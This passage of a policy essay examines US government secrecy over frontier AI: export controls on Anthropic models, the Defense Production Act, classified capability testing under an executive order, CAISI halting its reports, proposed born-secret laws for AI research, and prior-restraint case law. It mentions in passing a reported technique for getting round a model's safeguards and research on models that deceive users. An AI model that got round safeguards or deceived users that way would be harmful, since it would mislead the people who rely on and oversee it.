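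The case became public largely because Anthropic had to explain to its customers why a product was no longer available. The department sends this kind of letter to one company and doesn't have to publish it. If Lutnick had sent one about an unreleased model, and Anthropic had kept quiet to avoid annoying the government, outsiders might never have heard about it.

The controls lasted 18 days. On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners," their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on releases of future models, and report malicious activity (Reuters, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*,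 The Straits Times). Anthropic had also trained a new filter that, by its account, blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it blocked more harmless requests too. The company promised officials earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security.

The government therefore gained influence over later releases, although its legal authority for the original order was doubtful. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court on June 23 to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, leaving little for the court to block.

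OpenAI delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, without being ordered to, and limited access to a small group of vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about "the government picking the customers", but the company complied. The Atomic Energy Commission had similar success in the 1960s when it asked four companies to stop their centrifuge research.

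Export controls are a limited means of secrecy because they keep technology from foreigners but not from Americans, and they generally don't cover technology that a company has already published. They are therefore better suited to restricting a product or an unpublished method than to suppressing a paper. Officials who used licenses to stop publication would also face free-speech objections. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts a 1990s case in which a federal trial court accepted similar objections from an academic who had written encryption software.

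### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get what it needed from industry. A president can use it to make companies fill defense orders first, and to allocate materials, services and facilities. In an AI emergency, a president might use it to put a government training run ahead of other customers' work at a commercial data center. The law firm Jones Walker describes the allocation power as largely untested since the Korean War, so it is unclear how far a court would let a president take it. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it.

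On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. He wanted the military to be able to use Claude for "all lawful uses", without the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) wrote the next day that the legality depended on what the government demanded, and that the statute's ambiguities could favor either side. Making a company sell the military something it already sells would be fairly close to the Act's original purpose, but it would be much harder to justify making the company train a different model or give up contract terms it had always insisted on.

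Hegseth never tested the point. By the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the idea, Lawfare reported, and Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk instead. In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that the declaration was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The court also noted that the earlier threat would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

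The Act is weak authority for secrecy because it governs what a company must supply rather than what it may say. An executive who received a priority order could ordinarily tell people about it. Congress did limit the release of confidential business information collected under the Act, but that limit binds officials and protects the company. Presidents have also used the Act openly. President Trump invoked it in a public memo in June 2026 to speed up munitions production and relied on voluntary agreements with industry, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

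The Defense Production Act could help the government learn the scale and capability of private AI projects without disclosing them to the public. In October 2023 President Biden relied on it to require AI developers to report on their largest training runs and their safety tests. The requirement lapsed when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

The Act might also support a secret project indirectly. If officials used it to force a company to accept a defense order that involved classified work, the classification rules would keep that work secret. But the staff would first have to sign nondisclosure agreements, and it isn't obvious that a president could use the Act to force them to sign.

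### A cheaper way to train a model

If a company found a way to train a frontier model for a tenth of the usual cost, the method would be valuable to any government short of chips.

If the company did the work with its own money and no classified information, American officials would have little power to keep the method secret. The Atomic Energy Act doesn't apply because the method isn't nuclear, and officials can't classify it unless the government first acquires an interest in it, for example by buying the rights. Under the Defense Production Act, they might be able to require the company to serve the government before other customers, but they couldn't stop it from describing the method to others.

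Export controls would be their best option. The Commerce Department could send the company a letter like the one about Fable 5, requiring a license before any foreigner saw the method. A training method arguably fits the legal definition of technology better than a finished model does, because people use the method to develop something else. The department would still have to explain what controlled item the method helps develop, which is not obvious while the rule on model weights goes unenforced. The company would have to keep its foreign researchers away from the method, which could be very disruptive, but it could tell its American staff and announce that the method existed. If the company had already posted the details online, the department would probably be too late. Mark and Scher think agencies would need new legislation to classify private AI research.

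If the government paid for the work, the outcome would depend on the type of funding. Under a classified research contract, officials could classify the method as soon as they judged that disclosure would damage national security, and the basic-research exception probably wouldn't stop them. The company might then be unable to use its own discovery in commercial products, because engineers without clearances couldn't work on it. The public might not know that the contract existed. Under an ordinary university grant for fundamental research, the researchers would normally be free to publish unless the agency had decided at the start to classify the work.

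The timing would also matter, because if the company had discovered the method before it signed the contract, it could argue that the government had neither produced nor controlled the method. Dated notebooks would help the company prove when it made the discovery.

If the company had done the work privately but then applied for a patent, the Patent Office could show the application to the Defense Department and order the company to keep the method secret, possibly for decades. The company could ask for compensation, but it couldn't publish or license the method without permission. A competitor that independently found the same method and never applied for a patent would not be subject to the order and could post the method online.

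## Classified government testing of AI models

In April 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet could help people develop such weapons. The tests took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. The NNSA then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot program due to run until February 2025. Anthropic disclosed the program in November 2024 but withheld the findings because of their sensitivity.

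The sensitive parts of the testing were the government's questions and its judgments of the answers, since any customer could use Claude itself. A precise question about weapon design can reveal which details matter. The judgments are more sensitive. If Claude had offered ten ways around a design problem and an examiner had marked the seventh correct, anyone who saw the mark could put the same question to Claude and know which answer to trust. The examiner would also have confirmed Restricted Data, which people with access are not allowed to do. An outside researcher could ask Claude similar questions but, without a clearance, couldn't reliably tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

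A government can hide a model's capabilities without classifying the model, because its test results are its own information and it can classify them. This hides less once the model is on sale, since customers can run their own tests, though usually only with the safeguards switched on. Before release, the company and the government may have the only results.

In October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. In June 2026, President Trump ordered classified tests of how well AI models can hack.

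### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on June 2. In May, he had rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it. Most of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government networks and critical infrastructure. Section 3 covers frontier models and gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up two things.

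The agencies had to develop a "classified benchmarking process", a standard set of secret tests of what models can do in cyber operations. They also had to choose the score or other threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, makes that determination. He must consult other officials, including the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, but doesn't need their agreement.

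The other was a voluntary framework for AI companies. A company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The public release might come later still, so the government could have a model for much more than 30 days before the public does. The earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. David Sacks, a White House adviser who reportedly led the opposition to that draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

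Trump ruled out using Section 3 to create a mandatory license for new models. But Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model and still get the label. The text allows this, although the NSA would find it hard to test an unreleased model without the developer's help. It could instead wait for the release and test the model like any other customer.

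Developers may not learn how their models performed, because officials share assessments with them only "as appropriate". Lawyers at Ropes & Gray warned that a company might not know in advance whether its model crosses the threshold. They also noted that the public would have no chance to comment on the criteria, although it normally does when a federal agency sets a standard.

The order does not require anyone to report test results to Congress, publish them, or name the covered models. It does not forbid these disclosures either, and congressional committees can still use their own powers to request the information. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objected that the order provided no unclassified summary for Congress and no role for the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The scale of the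 testing is also hard to determine. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated and leaves unclear what resources the benchmarking will get.

The order also doesn't set out the "use" requirements that apply to government access. This matters because a test of how well a model breaks into computers also shows an intelligence agency what it could do with that model. Three days after signing the order, Trump told national security agencies in a memorandum to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff.

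### The framework

Officials finished the framework around the start of August. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House has not published the framework, so most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing an Axios story based on three unnamed sources, reported that the framework covers only models whose developers keep the weights private. The sources also said that the framework and the tests would remain classified.

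CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* noted in September that companies don't have to say whether they took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, voluntarily disclosed that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The first batch of records had 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found that officials had redacted almost everything of interest. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. But the government still refused to release the key documents, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

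Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index of withheld records that came with the October 30 refusal. The index listed 30 records totaling 60 pages. One was the framework itself, a seven-page Word document dated July 31. Another was a draft executive order from May, which the government offered as its only record on the program's legal authority. The other 28 were messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release.

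The earliest of those messages dates from June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework. This fits what happened with GPT-5.6. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that a limited preview gave the government time to assess the model before its public launch on July 9.

The government claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". This matches neither the "serious" damage that defines Secret information nor the "exceptionally grave" damage that defines Top Secret, so it is unclear how sensitive officials think the framework is. Officials gave a more ordinary reason for withholding the partners' names, saying they came from companies' confidential customer lists. That could justify withholding the names even if none were classified. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling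 on any of these claims by November 6.

### CAISI stops publishing

CAISI, a small civilian center in the Commerce Department, had been the main federal body that tested AI models before release. It also published reports on what models could do and how they compared. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would give the center new models to test for security flaws. By May 11 the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, and officials did not immediately explain why (Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026)).

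In June, Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, quoted unnamed people who said the White House had told CAISI to remove the announcement while officials completed the executive order. They said National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials had since told the center to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models internally.

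A short pause in publishing would have been reasonable while officials decided which results the new classified process would cover. They finished the framework by August, and Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped. But CAISI had still not resumed publishing by November 8, when the AP reported on the pause.

By November the administration had renamed the center CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). An informal arrangement like this needn't leave a public record. The center was also in a poor position to resist pressure, with no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House had forced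 out one director in April within days of his arrival, and his replacement resigned after a few months.

In October, Trump chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, also joined. By the time of the AP's report, the White House said Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. It didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, so it is unclear whether the Force will control the center's tests or let it publish again. Some people thought closer ties to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice saw the appointments as evidence that the administration wanted to treat model safety as a national security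 matter that officials decide in secret.

### The case for secrecy and the case against it

The government has a good reason to keep some test results secret, because attackers could use them. If the NSA published a report showing that a model could break into one brand of industrial controller but not another, criminals would know which model to use and which factories to attack. The tests might also reveal the limits of American defenses. Hickok, who opposes the order's secrecy, accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and can't detect. If the test questions were public, developers could also train their models on them, which would make the scores less useful.

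Semafor's columnist adds that an early look at new models could help the government with offensive and defensive cyber work, and that it would want to keep that work private anyway. He suspects the government doesn't have much to hide yet, because most of the expertise is in private companies. If so, some of the secrecy may be protecting officials from embarrassment, which is not a lawful reason for classification.

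Critics compare AI testing with drug approval and car crash tests, where the government publishes its criteria and much of its evidence. The comparison is fairer for the criteria than for the detailed results, because detailed AI results, unlike a crash-test report, could help someone cause the harm being tested for.

Another objection is that secret tests make favoritism easy. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get access to them. That overstates the order's formal effect, because companies can legally decline to take part. But Anthropic had switched off two of its models that summer because of an export-control directive, and a court later found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against the company. A developer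 might well feel unable to refuse a voluntary request. If officials treated two similar models differently, outsiders couldn't compare the scores to see whether there was a good reason.

The secrecy also limits what legislators know when they write related laws. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) notes that Congress faced a September 30 deadline to decide whether to renew legal protections for the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws. Meanwhile, models were going through a review whose terms the government had not published.

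CAISI's earlier openness had little protection, however. The Congressional Research Service notes that the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. So when officials wanted the center to stop issuing reports, they apparently only had to tell it to.

### What the government could publish

Officials could disclose a good deal without helping attackers. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls. For decades, the government published technical thresholds for these controls, such as encryption key length, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could tell whether the rules applied to them without seeing the secret tests. De Mooy proposes a similar public threshold for AI, based on computing power or capability. Computing power would be easier to check, but it is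 a crude measure, since a small model trained for hacking might be more dangerous than a much larger general one.

| Information | How it could help an attacker | Whether officials could publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions and marked answers | Reveals secrets, or confirms which of a model's answers are right | No |
| Software flaws that a model found | Gives the attacker a way in | Only after the owners have fixed them |
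| Ways around a model's safeguards | Lets the attacker misuse the model | Only after the developer has blocked them |
| A model's overall score | Shows which model is worth using or stealing | Usually, once the model is on sale |
| Whether a model is "covered" | Much the same, but less precise | Yes, at release |
| Which models the government tested, and for how long | Very little | Yes |
| The legal authority, and the criteria for trusted partners | Very little | Yes |

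Overall scores are the hardest case. Attackers can test a model themselves once it is on sale, so publishing its score adds little to what they can learn. The risk is greater before release, when foreign spies would learn from a high score which company's weights to steal. Officials could avoid most of that risk by waiting to publish the score until the model is released.

A nuclear score needs more care, because outsiders can't easily measure nuclear knowledge. A statement that a model gave no significant help with weapon design would be reassuring without confirming any particular answer. But officials couldn't make such statements only about the safe models, because their silence about another model would suggest that it was worth asking about weapon design. They would have to either publish nothing about any model's nuclear knowledge or delay a model's release until the developer had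 fixed the problem, and the voluntary framework gives them no power to require a delay.

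## A secret-from-creation law for AI research

When the government classifies its tests of an AI model, the company that built the model can still publish how it built it. A few authors have proposed a law that would let officials keep such research secret, citing the Atomic Energy Act as precedent.

### The proposals

Mark and Scher describe two complementary controls. Developers would need the government's approval before releasing a model, and researchers couldn't publish their findings until the government declassified them. Certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including private research, and publishing it would carry much the same consequences as publishing other classified information. Mark and Scher call both policies sound, though they don't specifically endorse making them a priority.

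They don't list the kinds of research they have in mind or make clear when the secrecy would begin. They discuss AI research that is born secret, like nuclear data. But if an agency has to classify the research first, a researcher is free to talk about her work until the agency acts.

A draft treaty has more detail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Aaron Scher worked on both proposals, so they are not independent of each other. Article VIII of the treaty restricts four kinds of research:

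- Better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically cut the computing it needs.
- Ways of training a model across scattered sites that nobody monitors, or of evading the treaty's limits on computing.
- Advances in manufacturing AI chips.
- Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modeling, stays free as long as it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

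An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort the restricted research into two classes. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent "prohibited" research, and nobody could fund, teach or publish it. The division could also propose new boundaries. In an urgent case, the director-general of its parent body could change the boundaries immediately, and so could ban a line of research in every member country. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto.

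The proposed law goes further than the Atomic Energy Act, because doing the research could itself be an offense. It would also have each government set up a secure way to report and contain inadvertent discoveries.

According to the investor Marc Andreessen, American officials have also considered something similar. He met with Biden administration officials in May 2024 and came away "very scared", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He described the meeting that December in an interview with Bari Weiss, The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He says he objected that nobody could restrict the mathematics behind AI because it was already public, and that the officials replied that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and would do the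 same to AI mathematics if it decided it needed to.

Andreessen's business partner, Ben Horowitz, gave a milder account of the meeting in *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (AWG, 2026). Horowitz says he told an official that regulating models amounted to outlawing math, and that the official answered, "Yes, we can do that," and cited nuclear physics in the 1940s. As Horowitz tells it, the official claimed the government had this power but did not announce a plan to use it. Horowitz isn't an independent witness, and Andreessen opposed the administration politically and had given at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump.

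### Why Congress would have to act

If an official did say that, he was probably wrong about the law. In the 1940s, Congress passed a statute to make nuclear information secret, but it has passed nothing similar for AI. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has standing authority to classify sensitive AI research, though they say emergency powers might be enough to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency.

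An administration could try to stretch an older law, as the Commerce Department arguably did when it used export controls against Fable 5. But two recent Supreme Court decisions have made this harder. The first, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), concerned a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction". The agency read this to mean that it could make coal plants either produce less electricity or subsidize cleaner sources. The Court rejected that reading because a plan that could have substantially restructured the energy market needed "clear congressional authorization". Lawyers call this the major questions doctrine. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a rule about what AI researchers may publish would very likely count as a major question.

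In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and decide for themselves what it means. Judges may still consider the agency's view, and they give it more weight if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time. A new claim that the Defense Production Act of 1950 gives an agency power over AI research would lack that consistency.

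Judges are often reluctant to interfere in matters of national security, but that would help the government only if it had a statute for them to interpret generously. A president can use an executive order to bind officials and contractors, but not to make it a crime for a private researcher to publish her own work.

Mark and Scher think Congress wouldn't have to name every technique if the statute clearly gave an agency power to restrict research, though the law would still have to survive a free-speech challenge. They also want Congress to exempt the agency from the usual rulemaking procedure. White House review, public comment and a second White House review can take about eight months, not counting drafting. That is slow for AI, but the comment period lets outsiders see and object to the definition of what will be secret. If an agency skipped that step and then classified its guidance,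 researchers might not be able to find out what the law forbade.

### Drafting the definition

Under a secret-from-creation law, a researcher has to be able to apply the definition to her own idea on the day she has it. The transformer, a neural network design, is a useful test. Google researchers published it in 2017 as a better way to translate languages, and most large language models now use it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

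Suppose that in 2016 Congress had copied the form of the Atomic Energy Act and restricted "all data" on AI under one of these definitions:

- By subject: all data concerning the design or training of general-purpose AI systems.
- By computing power: all data concerning AI training runs of more than 10^24 operations, the level above which the treaty would ban training.
- By capability gained: all data concerning methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose AI, or dramatically reduce the computing needed to develop it. This is close to Article VIII.

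A definition by subject might not have covered the transformer, because its inventors presented it as a system for translation, which is a specific application. Congress could have avoided this by leaving out "general-purpose", but then the law would have covered spam filters and undergraduate courses on neural networks. Even with that term, the definition would cover much harmless work today, such as a paper on training a general-purpose chatbot to refuse requests for bomb instructions. It would not cover research on faster chips, which the treaty's drafters had to list separately.

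Computing power is much easier to measure, but this definition would not have covered the transformer when it was invented. The Google team trained its larger translation model in three and a half days on one machine with eight chips, using far fewer than 10^24 operations. Researchers often test a method in small experiments before scaling it up, so the definition might have covered the transformer only once companies were using it in enormous training runs, years after it was widely known. It would also have covered the electricity bill for each of those runs, and a large model that could only drive cars.

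A threshold would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computing needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^24 operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10^22 operations in about a week. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training by capability, but they chose computing thresholds because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained.

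A definition of secret research based on capability has the same difficulty. It fits the transformer well in hindsight, but in 2017 the inventors knew only that they had a better translator that was cheaper to train. The estimate of 7.2 came out in 2024. They could have published the AI equivalent of Restricted Data with no way of knowing it. The definition would also miss gradual progress. Nine improvements of 25% each multiply to more than 7.2, but few people would call any one of them dramatic. It could also cover safety work by mistake, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more capable.

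Capability is probably the right thing to regulate, since it is what worries lawmakers, but someone would have to judge each method. The treaty's drafters seem to accept this, because their Research Controls division would answer researchers' questions and keep revising the boundaries. The Energy Department makes a similar judgment about new ways of separating isotopes. A workable American law might therefore require researchers to submit certain kinds of results and wait a fixed time for a decision. This would burden AI research heavily, but researchers would at least find out whether a result was restricted, which they wouldn't if their ideas were born secret.

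### How far the nuclear comparison holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, partly because it can show which nuclear policies would fail if governments tried them on AI. Born secrecy may be one of those policies.

Secrecy has never been the only barrier to building a nuclear bomb, because someone who steals a design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments guard. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to this material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Chips are scarce and expensive, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data center with around 10,000 H100s, though finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. But unlike a bomb design, which doesn't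 produce any uranium, a better training method has the same effect as adding chips. A closer nuclear parallel would be a cheaper way to enrich uranium, because it makes the scarce material easier to get. Secrecy about training methods could therefore be very valuable, but a leak would also weaken the controls on chips.

The AI field is also much larger and more commercial than atomic research was in 1946. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. They think only a few hundred people are critical to frontier development, which would make the work easier to monitor. But a secrecy law would have to bind everyone who might read a result or rediscover it. Companies already keep many of their best methods as trade secrets, so the law might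 most affect universities and companies that publish openly.

Restricted Data covers nuclear energy as well as weapons. Critics often point out that AI has many uses and a nuclear weapon has only one, which is true but leaves out civilian reactors. Commercial interest in those reactors helped to loosen the rules in 1954. AI companies already have large civilian businesses, so they would probably press Congress to loosen an AI secrecy law as soon as it passed.

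Prior publication limited nuclear secrecy as well, since physicists had worked out the basic science of fission in the open. The government could still try to build the hydrogen bomb in secret because it ran the laboratories. With AI, the public already has the transformer and the weights of many capable models, so a new law could hide only later improvements. With threefold gains a year, these improvements might soon be worth hiding, but many would be new combinations of public ideas that other researchers could find independently.

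Some of those researchers would be abroad, where an American law wouldn't bind them. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which is one reason they want a treaty. Congress would also have to decide how to treat foreign discoveries. If it treated them as the Atomic Energy Act treats foreign nuclear data, Americans might have to wait for officials to release a method before discussing it, even if a laboratory in Beijing had already posted it online.

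### Whether secrecy would slow rivals or safety work

Imperfect secrecy can still be useful. If one company finds a method worth two years of progress and rivals need six months to steal or rediscover it, the company gains six months. The wartime decision to withhold the graphite result may have delayed Germany by much more than that. Mark and Scher also point out that there are no widely publicized reports of nuclear weapons outside state control. They concede that secrecy may have contributed to this indirectly, and the difficulty of getting plutonium or enriched uranium probably explains more of it.

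The obvious objection to such a law is espionage. Horowitz argues that the Soviets copied the American bomb part for part, and that classification therefore "didn't do anything positive". That goes too far, because the Soviets had to steal the design and could presumably have had it sooner if it had been published. Toby Ord is more careful in a 2022 work that Hatz reviews. He expects that even if security were as tight as at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, key ideas about AI would leak at a similar rate and rivals would stay close behind.

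Leaking is also easier now. Mark and Scher cite the case of Jack Teixeira, who pleaded guilty after Top Secret documents circulated in Discord chat rooms in 2023. A ban on publishing would do little to prevent theft. If a company keeps a method secret for commercial reasons, spies can steal it just as easily after the ban, unless the law also makes the company improve its security.

Ord's argument also implies that researchers need to do safety work early, because a leading developer with rivals close behind can't count on having spare time for it just before building a very powerful system. A secrecy law could make early work harder, because outside researchers studying companies' models would know less about how those models were trained. Hatz also reports Zaidi and Dafoe's argument that secrecy can badly damage an organization's own deliberations and undermine the trust that rivals need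 to cooperate. Her review includes a study by Ding of American efforts to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Under a born-secret law, an American company might need official permission to tell a Chinese competitor how to stop a model from deceiving its users.

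Congress could exempt safety research. Article VIII doesn't name safety research among the permitted subjects, though work that didn't advance capabilities would fall outside the restrictions. But the exemption would be hard to keep narrow, because a paper that explains why a model deceives people may also have to explain how its developers trained it.

None of this evidence measures how much safety work secrecy would prevent, so the size of that harm is uncertain. The benefit of secrecy looks limited while foreign rivals are only months behind, because they would soon find many of the same methods. Restricted Data has no expiry date, so a law that copied the Atomic Energy Act could keep those methods from American safety researchers long after foreign rivals had caught up.

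Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to judge what a hidden project can do. Someone who can see a data center and knows from published research how much computing different capabilities require can roughly estimate what its owner could build. A single secret method that saved as much computing as the transformer did would make that estimate wrong by a factor of seven.

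## Free-speech limits on classifying private research

If Congress made some AI research secret from creation, a researcher who wanted to publish anyway would rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. American courts generally treat scientific writing as speech. They are especially hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid publication in advance rather than punish it afterwards.

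### The test for a prior restraint

The modern rule dates from the US Supreme Court's 1931 decision in *Near v. Minnesota*. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a scandalous newspaper as a public nuisance, and a prosecutor had used it against Jay Near, whose paper accused Minneapolis officials of tolerating gangsters. The justices struck the law down, even though it let a publisher defend himself by proving that his charges were true and his motives good. But they allowed for exceptions, writing that a government might stop a newspaper in wartime from printing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, a guide from the US government's Congressional-Executive Commission on China, says that later cases did little to clarify the doctrine.

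The most important of those cases came in 1971, when the government tried to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified Defense Department history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. In a short unsigned opinion, the Court said only that the government had not met its heavy burden of justifying the restraint. The well-known test comes from Justice Potter Stewart, who asked whether disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher attribute this test to the whole Court, but only Justice Byron White joined Stewart's opinion.

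White also noted that Congress had not authorized injunctions against publishing this kind of material. He left open what the Court would do if Congress had, and a secrecy law for AI could raise that question.

### How *The Progressive* came to court

Howard Morland, who wrote the 1979 hydrogen-bomb article, had an economics degree and had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and thought a model of a bomb would make his lectures more vivid. Morland (2005) described his research to a law-school symposium. In January 1978 he asked a physics seminar in Alabama whether anybody knew the secret, and a student from Oak Ridge, where the government made bomb parts, gave him a clue. He compared drawings in two encyclopedias. *The Progressive* then gave him an assignment and $500 for travel, and he took the unclassified tours of six bomb factories.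 He also interviewed five prominent experts, but each either didn't know the answer or didn't want to help. The crucial hint came from a Manhattan Project veteran, who looked at one of the encyclopedia drawings and mentioned a part it lacked.

In February 1979 the magazine asked the Energy Department to check the article's technical details. Officials replied that a significant portion was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The editors refused. They and Morland wanted a test case against the Atomic Energy Act, and their lawyer announced that they would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day.

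In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren recorded the government's two main arguments. The first was that the article contained a core of information that nobody had published before. The second was that even public facts could become secret if an author combined them in a way that threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. This second argument would allow the government to censor conclusions that a person drew entirely from public sources. The magazine answered that any diligent searcher could find the material, and that other countries already had it or could get it.

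Warren accepted the government's account of the facts. He gave weight to a sworn statement from Hans Bethe, the physicist whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950. Bethe said that the public literature did not reveal the design concepts in Morland's article. Warren conceded that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s who left a simple idea out of their equation for a chain reaction, an omission nobody noticed for about a year.

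He distinguished the case from the Pentagon Papers because those were historical, the government had shown little likely harm beyond embarrassment, and no statute like the Atomic Energy Act had been involved. He then compared the article to news of troop movements in wartime, which *Near* allowed a government to suppress. A "disparity of risk" seems to have decided the matter. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but the error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

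This reasoning weakens Stewart's test a good deal. Publication would at most have helped another country build a bomb sooner, if it chose to try. That harm is serious, but it isn't immediate in the ordinary sense. Warren wrote in his opinion that the article "could possibly" help a country move faster. In his formal findings, signed two days later, he went further and found that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage by speeding up other countries' work on the weapon. He therefore seems to have counted a faster route to a bomb as immediate harm. If a judge looks mainly at the worst outcome, a small chance of a large enough catastrophe could justify almost any restraint.

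Warren offered to appoint a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge to mediate. The parties did not agree to this, and on March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction against publishing the Restricted Data in the article.

### How the case ended

In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen-bomb tests on an open shelf at the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place, reasoning that the mistake did not put the information in the public domain. Officials classified his opinion and did not let the defendants read it, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

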